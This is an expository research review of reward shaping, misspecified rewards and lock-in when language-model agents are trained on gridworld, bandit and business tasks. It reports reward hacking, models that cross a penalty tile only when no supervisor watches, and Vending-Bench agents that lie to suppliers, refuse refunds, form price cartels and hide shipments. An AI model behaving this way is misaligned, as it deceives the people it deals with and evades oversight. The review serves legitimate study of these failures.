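$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

to the return. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so only the two ends remain. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount and the policies keep their order. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped and unshaped rewards are equivalent. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives the undiscounted version for software that controls a language-model agent, where the constant is the average potential of the starting states.

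Klassen also sets out a proof that covers discounted tasks with no fixed end. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which R is the immediate reward and a′ is the next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

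$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Since the equation has only one solution, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also show that any shaping reward that doesn't follow the formula can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to rule that out.

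The choice of potential affects how quickly the agent learns. Ideally, Φ(s) would equal the best return available from state s. The best action would then earn 0 on average and every other action would earn less, so the greedy strategy of looking only one step ahead would be optimal. Designers don't know these returns in advance, but they can estimate them. In one of the grid puzzles that Klassen describes, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves needed to get there.

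### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The shaping rewards cancel only if the discount factor in the shaping formula matches the one in the return and the potential is 0 at the end. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states both requirements, which are easy to get wrong. If a designer shapes rewards with γ at 0.99 but trains with undiscounted GRPO, the agent loses 1% of a state's potential every time it passes through. Each visit to a state with a potential of 10 then lowers the return by 0.1 points, which penalises the agent for spending time in promising states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be 0 in every state where a finite attempt can end, including failures as well as successes.

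Meeting both conditions makes the shaping useless to whole-trajectory GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so each one receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The advantages are the same as they would be without shaping, and a group in which every attempt fails still contributes nothing. Potential-based shaping can still help a method that gives credit to individual steps instead of comparing only totals.

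Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, therefore give up the guarantee deliberately. They train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a company's database from corrupted files. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with a known correct solution and gives them a potential between 0 and 1. The reward for a whole attempt is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

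where the first term is 1 if the agent submits work that passes the final check and 0 otherwise. Rewards for progress still cancel along the way, so the agent gains nothing by undoing work and doing it again. But the final potential remains, and it lets GRPO tell a near miss from an attempt that achieved nothing.

A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one earns at most 0.25, so a success always scores higher than a failure. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the average over many attempts can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy passes 15% of the time and makes no progress in its other attempts, while another always gets 90% of the way and never passes. The first averages 0.15 × 1.25 ≈ 0.19, and the second averages 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23. This example is extreme, because an agent that sometimes passes will usually make some progress when it fails. Such a reversal can happen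 only when the better policy passes less than 20% of the time, but Hu and colleagues put the pass rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly 10% or lower. They also trained a model with this reward on tasks they had built, and it then solved 65% more benchmark tasks at least once in five tries than it had before. The new tasks probably account for some of that improvement, but it suggests that the risk of a reversal may be worth taking.

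Adding a potential can't fix a base reward that is wrong. By the theorem, a potential preserves the order of the policies, so if the base reward ranks a shortcut first, the shaped reward will too. CoastRunners shows why designers need to know which part of a reward is the base. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, the game's score came from the targets, which weren't added to a reward for finishing. If the designers had added a potential to that score, the boat would still have circled in the lagoon. They would first have had to make finishing the race the base reward, and could then have used a potential that rose along the course to guide the boat.

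### Goals missing from the reward

A reward that omits some of what the designers value can make a shortcut the best policy, even if they value everything it includes and there is no discounting or repeatable bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the true reward rises with each of them. The written reward includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each one it includes. All the attributes are subject to a shared limit, so once the limit binds, the agent can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

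Their first result is that if the agent fully optimises the written reward and the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the written reward, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if the agent has no preference against the omitted attribute, because the attribute uses resources that could earn reward elsewhere.

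The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true reward is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality of engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. The designers choose to reward only revenue and engagement, so the written reward is A + B. Suppose, to make the arithmetic simple, that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

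| Stage | A | B | C | D | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation raises the true reward at first, because revenue and engagement started too low. It then reduces diversity and well-being by more than it adds elsewhere, and the true reward ends below where it started. If the written reward had also included diversity (C), three attributes would have ended at about 5.77 and community well-being at 0. The true reward would then have been 17.3, which is better than at the start but below the maximum of 20.

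Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful overall. If two attributes share 10 units and each unit is worth 1 point wherever it goes, the true reward is 10 under every division, even if one attribute gets nothing. The same is true of a relief plan whose only purpose is to maximise the total delivered.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has a true reward below any chosen level. Formally, for every number u, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u must be closed and bounded. This condition holds if and only if fully optimising any incomplete written reward pushes the true reward down to u or below, for every u, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

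The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the value of an extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to both the true reward and the use of resources, and that increasing any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit. The last resources spent on a named attribute then add almost nothing, while taking them from an omitted one does more and more damage. For example, let two attributes x and y share 10 units, and let the true reward be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, which falls faster and faster as either attribute shrinks. An even split gives about −0.01. If the written reward names only x and the minimum for y is 0, the agent chooses x = 10 and y = 0, for a true reward of about −1. If y can fall to −5, as a debt might, the agent chooses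 x = 15 and y = −5, and the true reward is about −148.

Real training may not meet these assumptions. It usually stops before the written reward reaches its maximum, and the second row of the table shows that stopping early can leave the designers better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the theorem among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective. The attributes may also not compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent can keep the omitted attributes exactly as they were, a suitably chosen written reward rises only when the true reward does. They consider this condition hard to meet in practice, because the designers would have to protect a large set of attributes they may not be able to list.

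## Why training settles on the first shortcut it finds

An agent can settle on the first routine it finds that earns a high reward and stop trying others, even when the written reward is right. This is called lock-in, and it is the usual explanation for the robot that walks into the water when it could have earned 50 points at the goal. A wrong reward doesn't explain that case, because it accounts for shortcuts that earn more than the intended policy, and the robot's shortcut earns less.

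### A half-finished lap in a group of four

GRPO reinforces an attempt only if it scores above its group's average, so a new strategy has to compete with a practised one as soon as it appears. Suppose three boats spend all fifty moves going back and forth on one arrow tile and earn 25 points each. The fourth sets off around the track and completes half a lap in four moves, earning 2 points, the same rate as going back and forth on a tile. It then bumps into a wall six times, losing 6 points, and spends its last forty moves going back and forth on the nearest arrow tile, earning 20. Its total of 16 is below the group's average of 22.75, so GRPO does not reinforce the attempt.

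| Attempt | Written reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The fourth boat would get the same −1.73 if it had fallen short by only a point or two, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. All its moves get that negative advantage, including the four that took it halfway round, so the model is less likely to set off at all in the next round.

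If all four boats go back and forth without a mistake, every score is 25 and every advantage is 0. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference copy still affects the model, and it pulls the model back towards its untrained state, not towards doing laps. In practice the boats still make small mistakes, so their scores differ a little and training continues, but it now mostly rewards the boats that go back and forth with the fewest mistakes.

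Alternatives to the shortcut also become rare. If the model tries something else in one attempt out of a hundred, about 4% of groups of four attempts will include one, compared with about 47% of groups of 64. The alternative also has to go well the first time, because training discourages a clumsy version of a good strategy along with the bad strategies.

### The gridworld experiments

Çağatan and Zhao offer the most direct evidence of lock-in in language-model agents. They converted Leike and colleagues' nine environments into text. At each step the model received the grid as characters, the four possible moves and a short history. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. The instructions left out the goal, the rewards and the dangers, partly so that models wouldn't recognise a well-known puzzle and imitate safe behaviour.

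The experiments began with four large models not trained on the task, each making 100 attempts per environment. In Absent Supervisor, an agent can reach its goal by a short route across a penalty tile or a longer route around it. The written reward subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the attempts. The hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. In Island Navigation, the grid with the robot and the water, the written reward and the hidden score are identical.

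| Model | Boat Race, written | Boat Race, hidden | Absent Supervisor, written | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 14.81 | 0.41 | 43.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 28.09 | 13.39 | 45.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 22.49 | 5.39 | 45.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45.45 |

Only Qwen3-235B-Thinking reliably completed laps. GPT-5-mini's hidden score of 12.66 equals about one and a half laps. In the attempt that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini started moving back and forth after move 36. More computation per step raised its average only to 21.2.

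Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking appears without any training. This reads too much into the results, because their published prompt lists earlier grids and moves but no points, so a model that had never trained on the track had no score to pursue. When it crosses an unexplained tile on the shortest route to a goal, it may not know what the tile does. High hidden scores can also be accidental. In an environment where one tile sometimes shuts the robot down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure of not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

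The training experiments are better evidence, since training does push the model towards a higher score. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO in groups of four. The results for the two largest were:

| Environment and model | Written reward before | Hidden score before | Written reward after | Hidden score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.20 | −23.08 | about 22 | about 0 |
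| Boat Race, 14B | −35.24 | −28.68 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.00 | −56.00 | about 25 (two of three runs) | about 10 (two of three runs) |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.50 | −62.50 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Island Navigation, 7B | −5.80 | same | still heads for the water | same |
| Island Navigation, 14B | −2.10 | same | about 45 in one of three runs | same |

The smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, followed the same patterns. In Absent Supervisor, their hidden score stayed near zero while the written reward climbed well above it.

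These experiments are small. Most of the larger settings had three runs, and the 14B runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor ended before converging because of a shortage of computing power. The grids have a few dozen cells at most. Çağatan and Zhao call testing on coding or tool-using agents an important next step.

Their explanation is that the models fail to explore because they are already competent. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds the shortcut before anything better, and GRPO then reinforces it. But the untrained Qwen2.5 models were hardly competent. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B and 7B models averaged exactly −50, the score for wandering about for all fifty moves.

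The agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017 also make this explanation doubtful. These were small neural networks with no knowledge of language, and one of them, Rainbow, began with entirely random moves and gradually made fewer of them over 900,000 steps. They too learned to go back and forth on the boat track and to cross the tile when the supervisor was absent. On the island, they learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Poor exploration could therefore explain the language models' failure on the island, but explaining the behavior in the other two environments requires a closer look at the rewards.

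### Boat Race: a tie between two routines

Laps and the back-and-forth routine both earn 25 points over fifty moves. Their rewards come in the same order (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so their returns are equal under any discount factor.

The trained models scored 22, which is 88% of the maximum written reward of 25 for a 50-move attempt. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum as about 50, but that figure is for the 100-move attempts in the original environment, and they had cut attempts to 50 moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did laps, earned 96% of the maximum, about 2 points more than the trained models. A boat that never leaves its tile but wastes two moves out of fifty would score exactly 22.

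Çağatan and Zhao say that the models never tried the lap-completing policy, which may be true. But even if one boat in a group had completed perfect laps for 25 points while the others earned 22, GRPO would have reinforced it only for making fewer mistakes. A perfect run on a single tile would have received the same advantage. Over many rounds, the written reward does not favor laps, which are also harder to perfect.

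They also suspect that GRPO makes the problem worse by assigning a single advantage to the whole attempt. Finer-grained credit would leave the same tie, because a boat that has just entered an arrow tile loses 1 point on its next move and can gain 2 on the move after, whether it goes on or turns back.

The tie in reward should also protect good behaviour. A model that already completed laps would earn as much as any rival, so lock-in might keep it on the track just as it kept the others on their tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did complete laps, but Çağatan and Zhao didn't train it, so nobody knows whether it would have continued.

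### Absent Supervisor: avoiding the tile only when watched

The reward values show what the trained models were probably doing here. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route earns a written reward of 47 when the supervisor is absent, while its hidden score is 17. When the supervisor is present, both are 17. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the best possible hidden score, which requires the long route, at about 40. With the supervisor present half the time, the averages are:

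| Policy | Written reward | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Always take the long route | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Take the short route only when unwatched | 43.5 | 28.5 | 15 |
| 7B model after training | about 25 | about 10 | about 15 |
| 14B model after training | about 40 | about 25 | about 15 |

The gap depends only on unwatched attempts, because the two scores agree whenever the supervisor is present. If an agent crosses the tile in a fraction q of its unwatched attempts, the average gap is

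$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times q = 15q$$

A gap of 15 therefore means the agent crosses the tile almost every time no one is watching. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at 14B, but in their rounded figures it is 15 for both models.

The two models differed in how they behaved when watched. An agent that always takes the short route can average at most 32. The 14B model averaged about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in most watched attempts. If the long route is worth 40, it avoided the tile in about 70% of them. Even if the long route took no more moves than the short one, it must have done so in over half. Luck in how often the supervisor appeared can't explain this. An agent that always took the short route would average 40 only if the supervisor were absent in about 77% of attempts, and the gap would then be 23.

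The 7B model's average scores are consistent with a policy that always takes the short route and wastes about seven moves, but a much clumsier version of the 14B model's policy could produce the same averages.

Çağatan and Zhao say that the model never discovers the safe path. Their 14B scores are hard to reconcile with this, since the model seems to have used the long route whenever crossing the tile would have lowered its score. GRPO can teach this distinction. If one run takes the long route and scores 40, its advantage is 1.73 in a watched group where the other three runs score 17, and −1.73 in an unwatched group where they score 47.

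The smaller models may well have settled on the first shortcut they found, because a policy that takes account of the supervisor would have earned them more reward. The 14B model's remaining failure has a different cause. Its shortcut does earn more reward when the supervisor is absent, and better exploration would only confirm that. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

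### Island Navigation: a cheap way to fail

In the island environment, the written reward ranks reaching the goal highest, and the four large models reached it without any training. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal, and GRPO reinforced that mistake.

The Qwen2.5 models' scores before training suggest that they already tended to end up in the water quickly and that training didn't have to find this shortcut. They averaged between −2.10 and −7.56. A model that wandered for a whole attempt would have lost 50 points, so unless successes offset long wanderings, most attempts ended in the water within a few moves. The 14B model scored −2.10 with no variation between runs.

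GRPO can then make the problem worse. Suppose four robots enter the water after two, two, three and five moves. Their scores are −2, −2, −3 and −5, so their advantages are about 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training most discourages the moves of the robot that stayed dry the longest, even though that robot had the best chance of finding the goal.

In Distributional Shift, another of the environments, a robot has to reach its goal past a lake of lava, and the layout changes between training and testing. The goal and the penalty for each move are the same as on the island, but moving into the lava loses 51 points. Three of the four untrained Qwen2.5 models averaged about −52, the score for making one ordinary move and then entering the lava. At first they failed as quickly as they had on the island, but training succeeded at every model size.

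The penalty for failing early may explain the difference. For example, three robots in a group might end their attempts after about two moves, while the fourth survives by wandering for all fifty moves.

| Environment | Three robots that fail early | One robot that wanders | Advantage for wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | −2 each | −50 | −1.73 |
| Distributional Shift | −52 each | −50 | 1.73 |

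Beside the lava, training reinforces staying alive, which gives later attempts more time to find the goal, while on the island it reinforces giving up that chance. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the grids have different layouts and the models may recognise lava more easily than water. But it is a reason to doubt that small language models get stuck in bad behaviour whenever they start with it. On the island, the bad behaviour they started with also gave nearly the best result the model could reach without finding the goal.

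The 14B model found the goal in one of its three runs and then scored close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about attributing this to the model's size because it didn't happen in the other two runs.

### Attempts to break lock-in

Çağatan and Zhao tried four changes to training, none of which altered the reward.

They first replaced GRPO with Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced to give credit to individual steps. *State2State* (2026) explains how it works. The program looks for states that several attempts at the same task passed through and compares the actions that the attempts took from each one. An action's advantage is then

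$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, as in GRPO, $A^S$ compares the action with other actions from the same state, and ω sets how much that comparison counts. For example, if two robots pass through the same cell and one then turns towards the goal while the other turns towards the water, GiGPO can credit the turn itself. If both turn towards the water, there is nothing to compare.

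GiGPO led to the same policies as GRPO on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that credit assignment isn't the main problem, since the models never try the better policy. This is convincing for Island Navigation. They didn't run GiGPO on Boat Race, where it probably wouldn't have helped anyway because the two routines tie.

Next they changed the prompt to encourage exploration. They asked the model to consider which parts of the grid it hadn't visited and told it that a path that looks worse can lead to a better outcome. The model explored more at first, but once it had found the short route in Absent Supervisor, it settled on the same unsafe policy, though later than before. They also extended the history from two steps to ten so that the model could detect when it was repeating itself, but this made no difference.

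Both tests used Absent Supervisor, so they are weak evidence about lock-in. The best policy under that environment's written reward includes crossing the tile when unwatched, so even a model that explored perfectly would have learned to do it. The island would have been a better place to try the exploration prompt, because more exploration could have raised the score there.

The last change was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the model's probabilities spread over many tokens. At a weight of 0.01, the models converged on the same shortcuts. At 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their scores swung wildly. Leike and colleagues used starting weights in the same range for A2C, their other agent, but it chose among four moves, whereas a language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

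Çağatan and Zhao suggest that random variation in single tokens is the wrong kind of exploration, because a different strategy requires many consistent choices in a row. Suppose a boat has just entered its first arrow tile and has a 90% chance of turning back at every cell. It needs seven more forward moves to finish the lap, and would make all seven about once in ten million tries. Doubling its chance of going forward to 20% raises that to about once in 78,000 tries. A language model could do better by planning a whole lap in its reasoning, but the prompt carried over only the latest grids and moves, so the model had to form the plan again at each step.

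### Greedy choices in simpler tasks

Other researchers have studied the same tendency with a multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot machines (called arms) that each pay out at random around their own fixed average. An agent has to try enough arms to find a good one without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. The written reward is the only score, so an agent can fail only by earning too little of it.

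*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on multi-armed bandit tasks. With ten arms and fifty pulls, the 2B model tried only 40% of the arms on average, while the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. They mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and kept to the best one they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

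The smallest model also had what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. When they gave it a history in which one arm appeared repeatedly, it chose that arm 96% of the time, however low the arm's reward. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy. Frequency bias might make a back-and-forth routine harder to leave, since every repetition adds another example to the model's recent history, but nobody has tested this on the boat track.

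A model can act greedily even when it knows the better choice. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out and follow Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard rule that adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average payout and picks the arm with the highest sum. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its reasoning. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. GPT-5-mini did something similar on the boat track when it noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating and then kept oscillating.

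Training didn't make this greediness worse. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning, and after 30,000 updates the share of arms it tried had risen by 12%. At 10,000 updates the share had fallen, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training made the model greedier. In histories with few repetitions, training also cut how often the model chose the most frequent arm from 70% to 35%.

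Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found a less favourable effect. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and tested them with 300. The table shows the 7B model's results over 64 attempts. A lost arm means the agent never chose the best arm again from pull 150 onwards.

| Agent | Average reward per pull | Greedy choices | Attempts with a lost best arm |
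|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 |
| Trained on the payouts | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 |
| Trained to imitate UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 |
| Purely greedy rule | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 |

Training raised the average reward and made the agent greedier, and in a few attempts the agent permanently stopped choosing the best arm. The counts are small, though, and the model trained on the payouts did so no more often than UCB.

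The model trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB gives a clearer view of how a greedy habit can develop. Chen and colleagues rewarded it for choosing the same arm as UCB, and it ended up earning slightly more than UCB. Its reasoning shows that it had changed the formula. Let t be the number of pulls so far and N the number of pulls of one arm. UCB gives that arm the bonus on the left, while the model's reasoning almost always used the one on the right:

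$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \qquad\qquad 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N}}$$

For an arm that the agent has tried four times, the UCB bonus grows from about 0.38 after 10 total pulls to 0.60 after 300, so UCB will eventually try it again. The model's version of the bonus stays at about 0.32, so the model may never return to an arm that does badly in its first few pulls. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, in which exploratory choices are rare and greedy ones are common. Late in an attempt, UCB nearly always picks the greedy arm, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating UCB by doing the same.

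In both studies, training moved the model towards what earned more reward. Their results on whether training increases exploration seem to conflict because the models started with different faults. Gemma 2 2B kept to a few arms and needed to try more. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B model made the greedy choice in only 49% of its first fifty pulls, compared with 83% for UCB, so it needed to make that choice more often.

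Exploration within an attempt also differs from exploration during training. A bandit agent faces new arms in every attempt and often benefits from trying them before the attempt ends, so training can reinforce the habit of trying things. On the island, a robot that explores gains nothing unless it reaches the goal, and it loses a point for every move it makes while exploring. When Schmied and colleagues added a bonus of 1 point for each untried arm, the share of arms the model tried rose from 50% to 70%.

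### The Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in which the model's reasoning narrows as well as its actions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: a bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake and the simulated online shop WebShop. On the bandit and Sokoban, scores improved early and then collapsed. In the bandit task, the models at first considered what each arm's name might mean and what reward it was likely to give, but later they repeated nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap and suggest that training amplified shortcuts already present in the model's reasoning.

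In experiments, the spread of rewards within a group often narrowed well before performance fell. In one Frozen Lake experiment with Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, when the agent was performing close to its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Model updates also spiked in size around then, and recovery was unlikely afterward. In the bandit task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the average reward peaked at step 120.

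A narrow spread of scores fits the calculation for the boats, where identical scores give GRPO no differences to learn from. But it doesn't show which behavior the agent has settled on, because the standard deviation can be close to 0 for a group of perfect attempts, boats on one tile, or robots in the water. On the boat track, a designer who watched only the written reward would see a high, steady score and might conclude that training had succeeded.

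Wang and colleagues responded by training only on the starting states whose attempts had the most varied rewards. In Frozen Lake with Proximal Policy Optimization, keeping the 75% of states with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The benefit under GRPO was modest. This filter can preserve variety while some remains, but it has nothing useful to select if every attempt from every starting state already takes the same shortcut.

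Training on WebShop didn't collapse under either method. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model's knowledge of language gave it a strong start and high early rewards. Initial competence seems to have protected the agent in their experiments, whereas Çağatan and Zhao blame it for lock-in. Both accounts can be right if the effect depends on which behaviour the model is already good at. Training has something good to reinforce if the model can already buy the right product, but not if it can only find the nearest water.

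## Shortcuts in simulated businesses, resource management and software tasks

Lock-in can only affect an agent that trains on the task, but much of the evidence from outside the gridworlds comes from agents that researchers tested without training. These agents may receive their rewards as text, but the rewards don't change their parameters. If such an agent falls into a bad routine, the cause must be what it learned earlier or what it has read since the task began.

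### Resource management over 100 steps

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four text simulations without training them further. Each model attempted each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step the model received the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

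In the easiest simulation, each of the two models had to keep one quantity near a target despite random changes, much as a body regulates its energy. Both largely succeeded. Another simulation had two quantities to regulate, each with a target of 100. The model earned 1 point for every unit it consumed, but when a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models sometimes drove one quantity far past its target while managing the other.

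GPT-4o mini did this to the greatest extent. In one attempt it kept both quantities in range for the first eight steps, then began adding too much to the second. From step 31, it increased the amount it added by 5 at almost every step. At step 99 it added 325 units to a quantity already more than 10,000 above its target, which earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 109,840 for the excess.

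A third simulation asked the model to divide up to 10 units per step between two stockpiles, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each extra unit shrank as a stockpile grew, and a separate penalty grew with the gap between the two. The attempts that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print show how much the timing varied:

| Simulation and model | When the drift set in | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
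| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Step 8, faster from step 31 | 10,978 above one target |
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | 227 above one target |
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | By step 62 | 131 above one target |
| Two stockpiles, Claude 3.5 Haiku | All units to one stockpile from step 11 | 1,076 and 154 |
| Two stockpiles, GPT-4o mini | All units to one stockpile from step 6 | 125 and 1,105 |

The failures in the second and third rows followed long periods of good behaviour, a pattern Pihlakas and Kuriakose emphasise, but both stockpile attempts collapsed within about ten steps. GPT-4o mini's attempt did so even though its instructions hinted that balancing the two was beneficial. The hint improved performance overall but did not prevent such failures.

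The one-sided routine earned fewer points than an even split would have. By the formulas in *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku's harvest in the fourth row was worth about 254 points, while an even split would have earned about 337. The model also lost about 21,400 points in penalties for the growing gap between its stockpiles. Even a greedy strategy, which maximizes immediate reward, would have done better. At step 11, putting all ten units into the larger stockpile earned about 5.6 points, while putting them into the smaller one would have earned about 6.3 and narrowed the gap.

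The desired behaviour also received the highest reward, so these failures are neither greedy nor, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out, true cases of gaming the reward. They resemble the robot that walks into the water, except that no training reinforced them.

One of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that the models continue the pattern in their own recent actions, which is close to the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit tasks. The remaining simulation supports this. The model harvests potatoes that regrow faster when it leaves more of them in the ground, up to a limit of 20. In one attempt GPT-4o mini fell into harvesting 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 from step 34, and it was still doing so at step 100, with the stock at its limit. It took 3 potatoes per step on average, although by the regrowth formula it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely. An agent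 bent on maximising would not have left them in the ground. (Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake and harvested too much.)

The accelerating run is harder to explain as repetition, unless the model was repeating the habit of adding 5 more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that earlier training may have taught models to add up separate rewards, which favours putting everything into one of them. They tested none of these explanations. A natural first test would be to remove the history, since they say the tasks can be done without it. The study shows that this kind of drift happens, but they don't report how often each failure occurred, and some attempts went well throughout.

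### A vending machine run for profit

The best recent models can pursue a goal for far more than 100 steps. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco and runs the business for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, restocks the machine and answers customers who want refunds. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings and doesn't train the models on this task. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the top models show no sign of getting worse over that time, but some of them make money in problematic ways.

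The written score is the money in the bank at the end, and the agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, the arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results for three new models and compares them with earlier ones. The balances come from agents running alone, averaged over several runs, while the conduct includes what they did in the arena:

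| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
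| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 told one lie that clearly meets this standard. It was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

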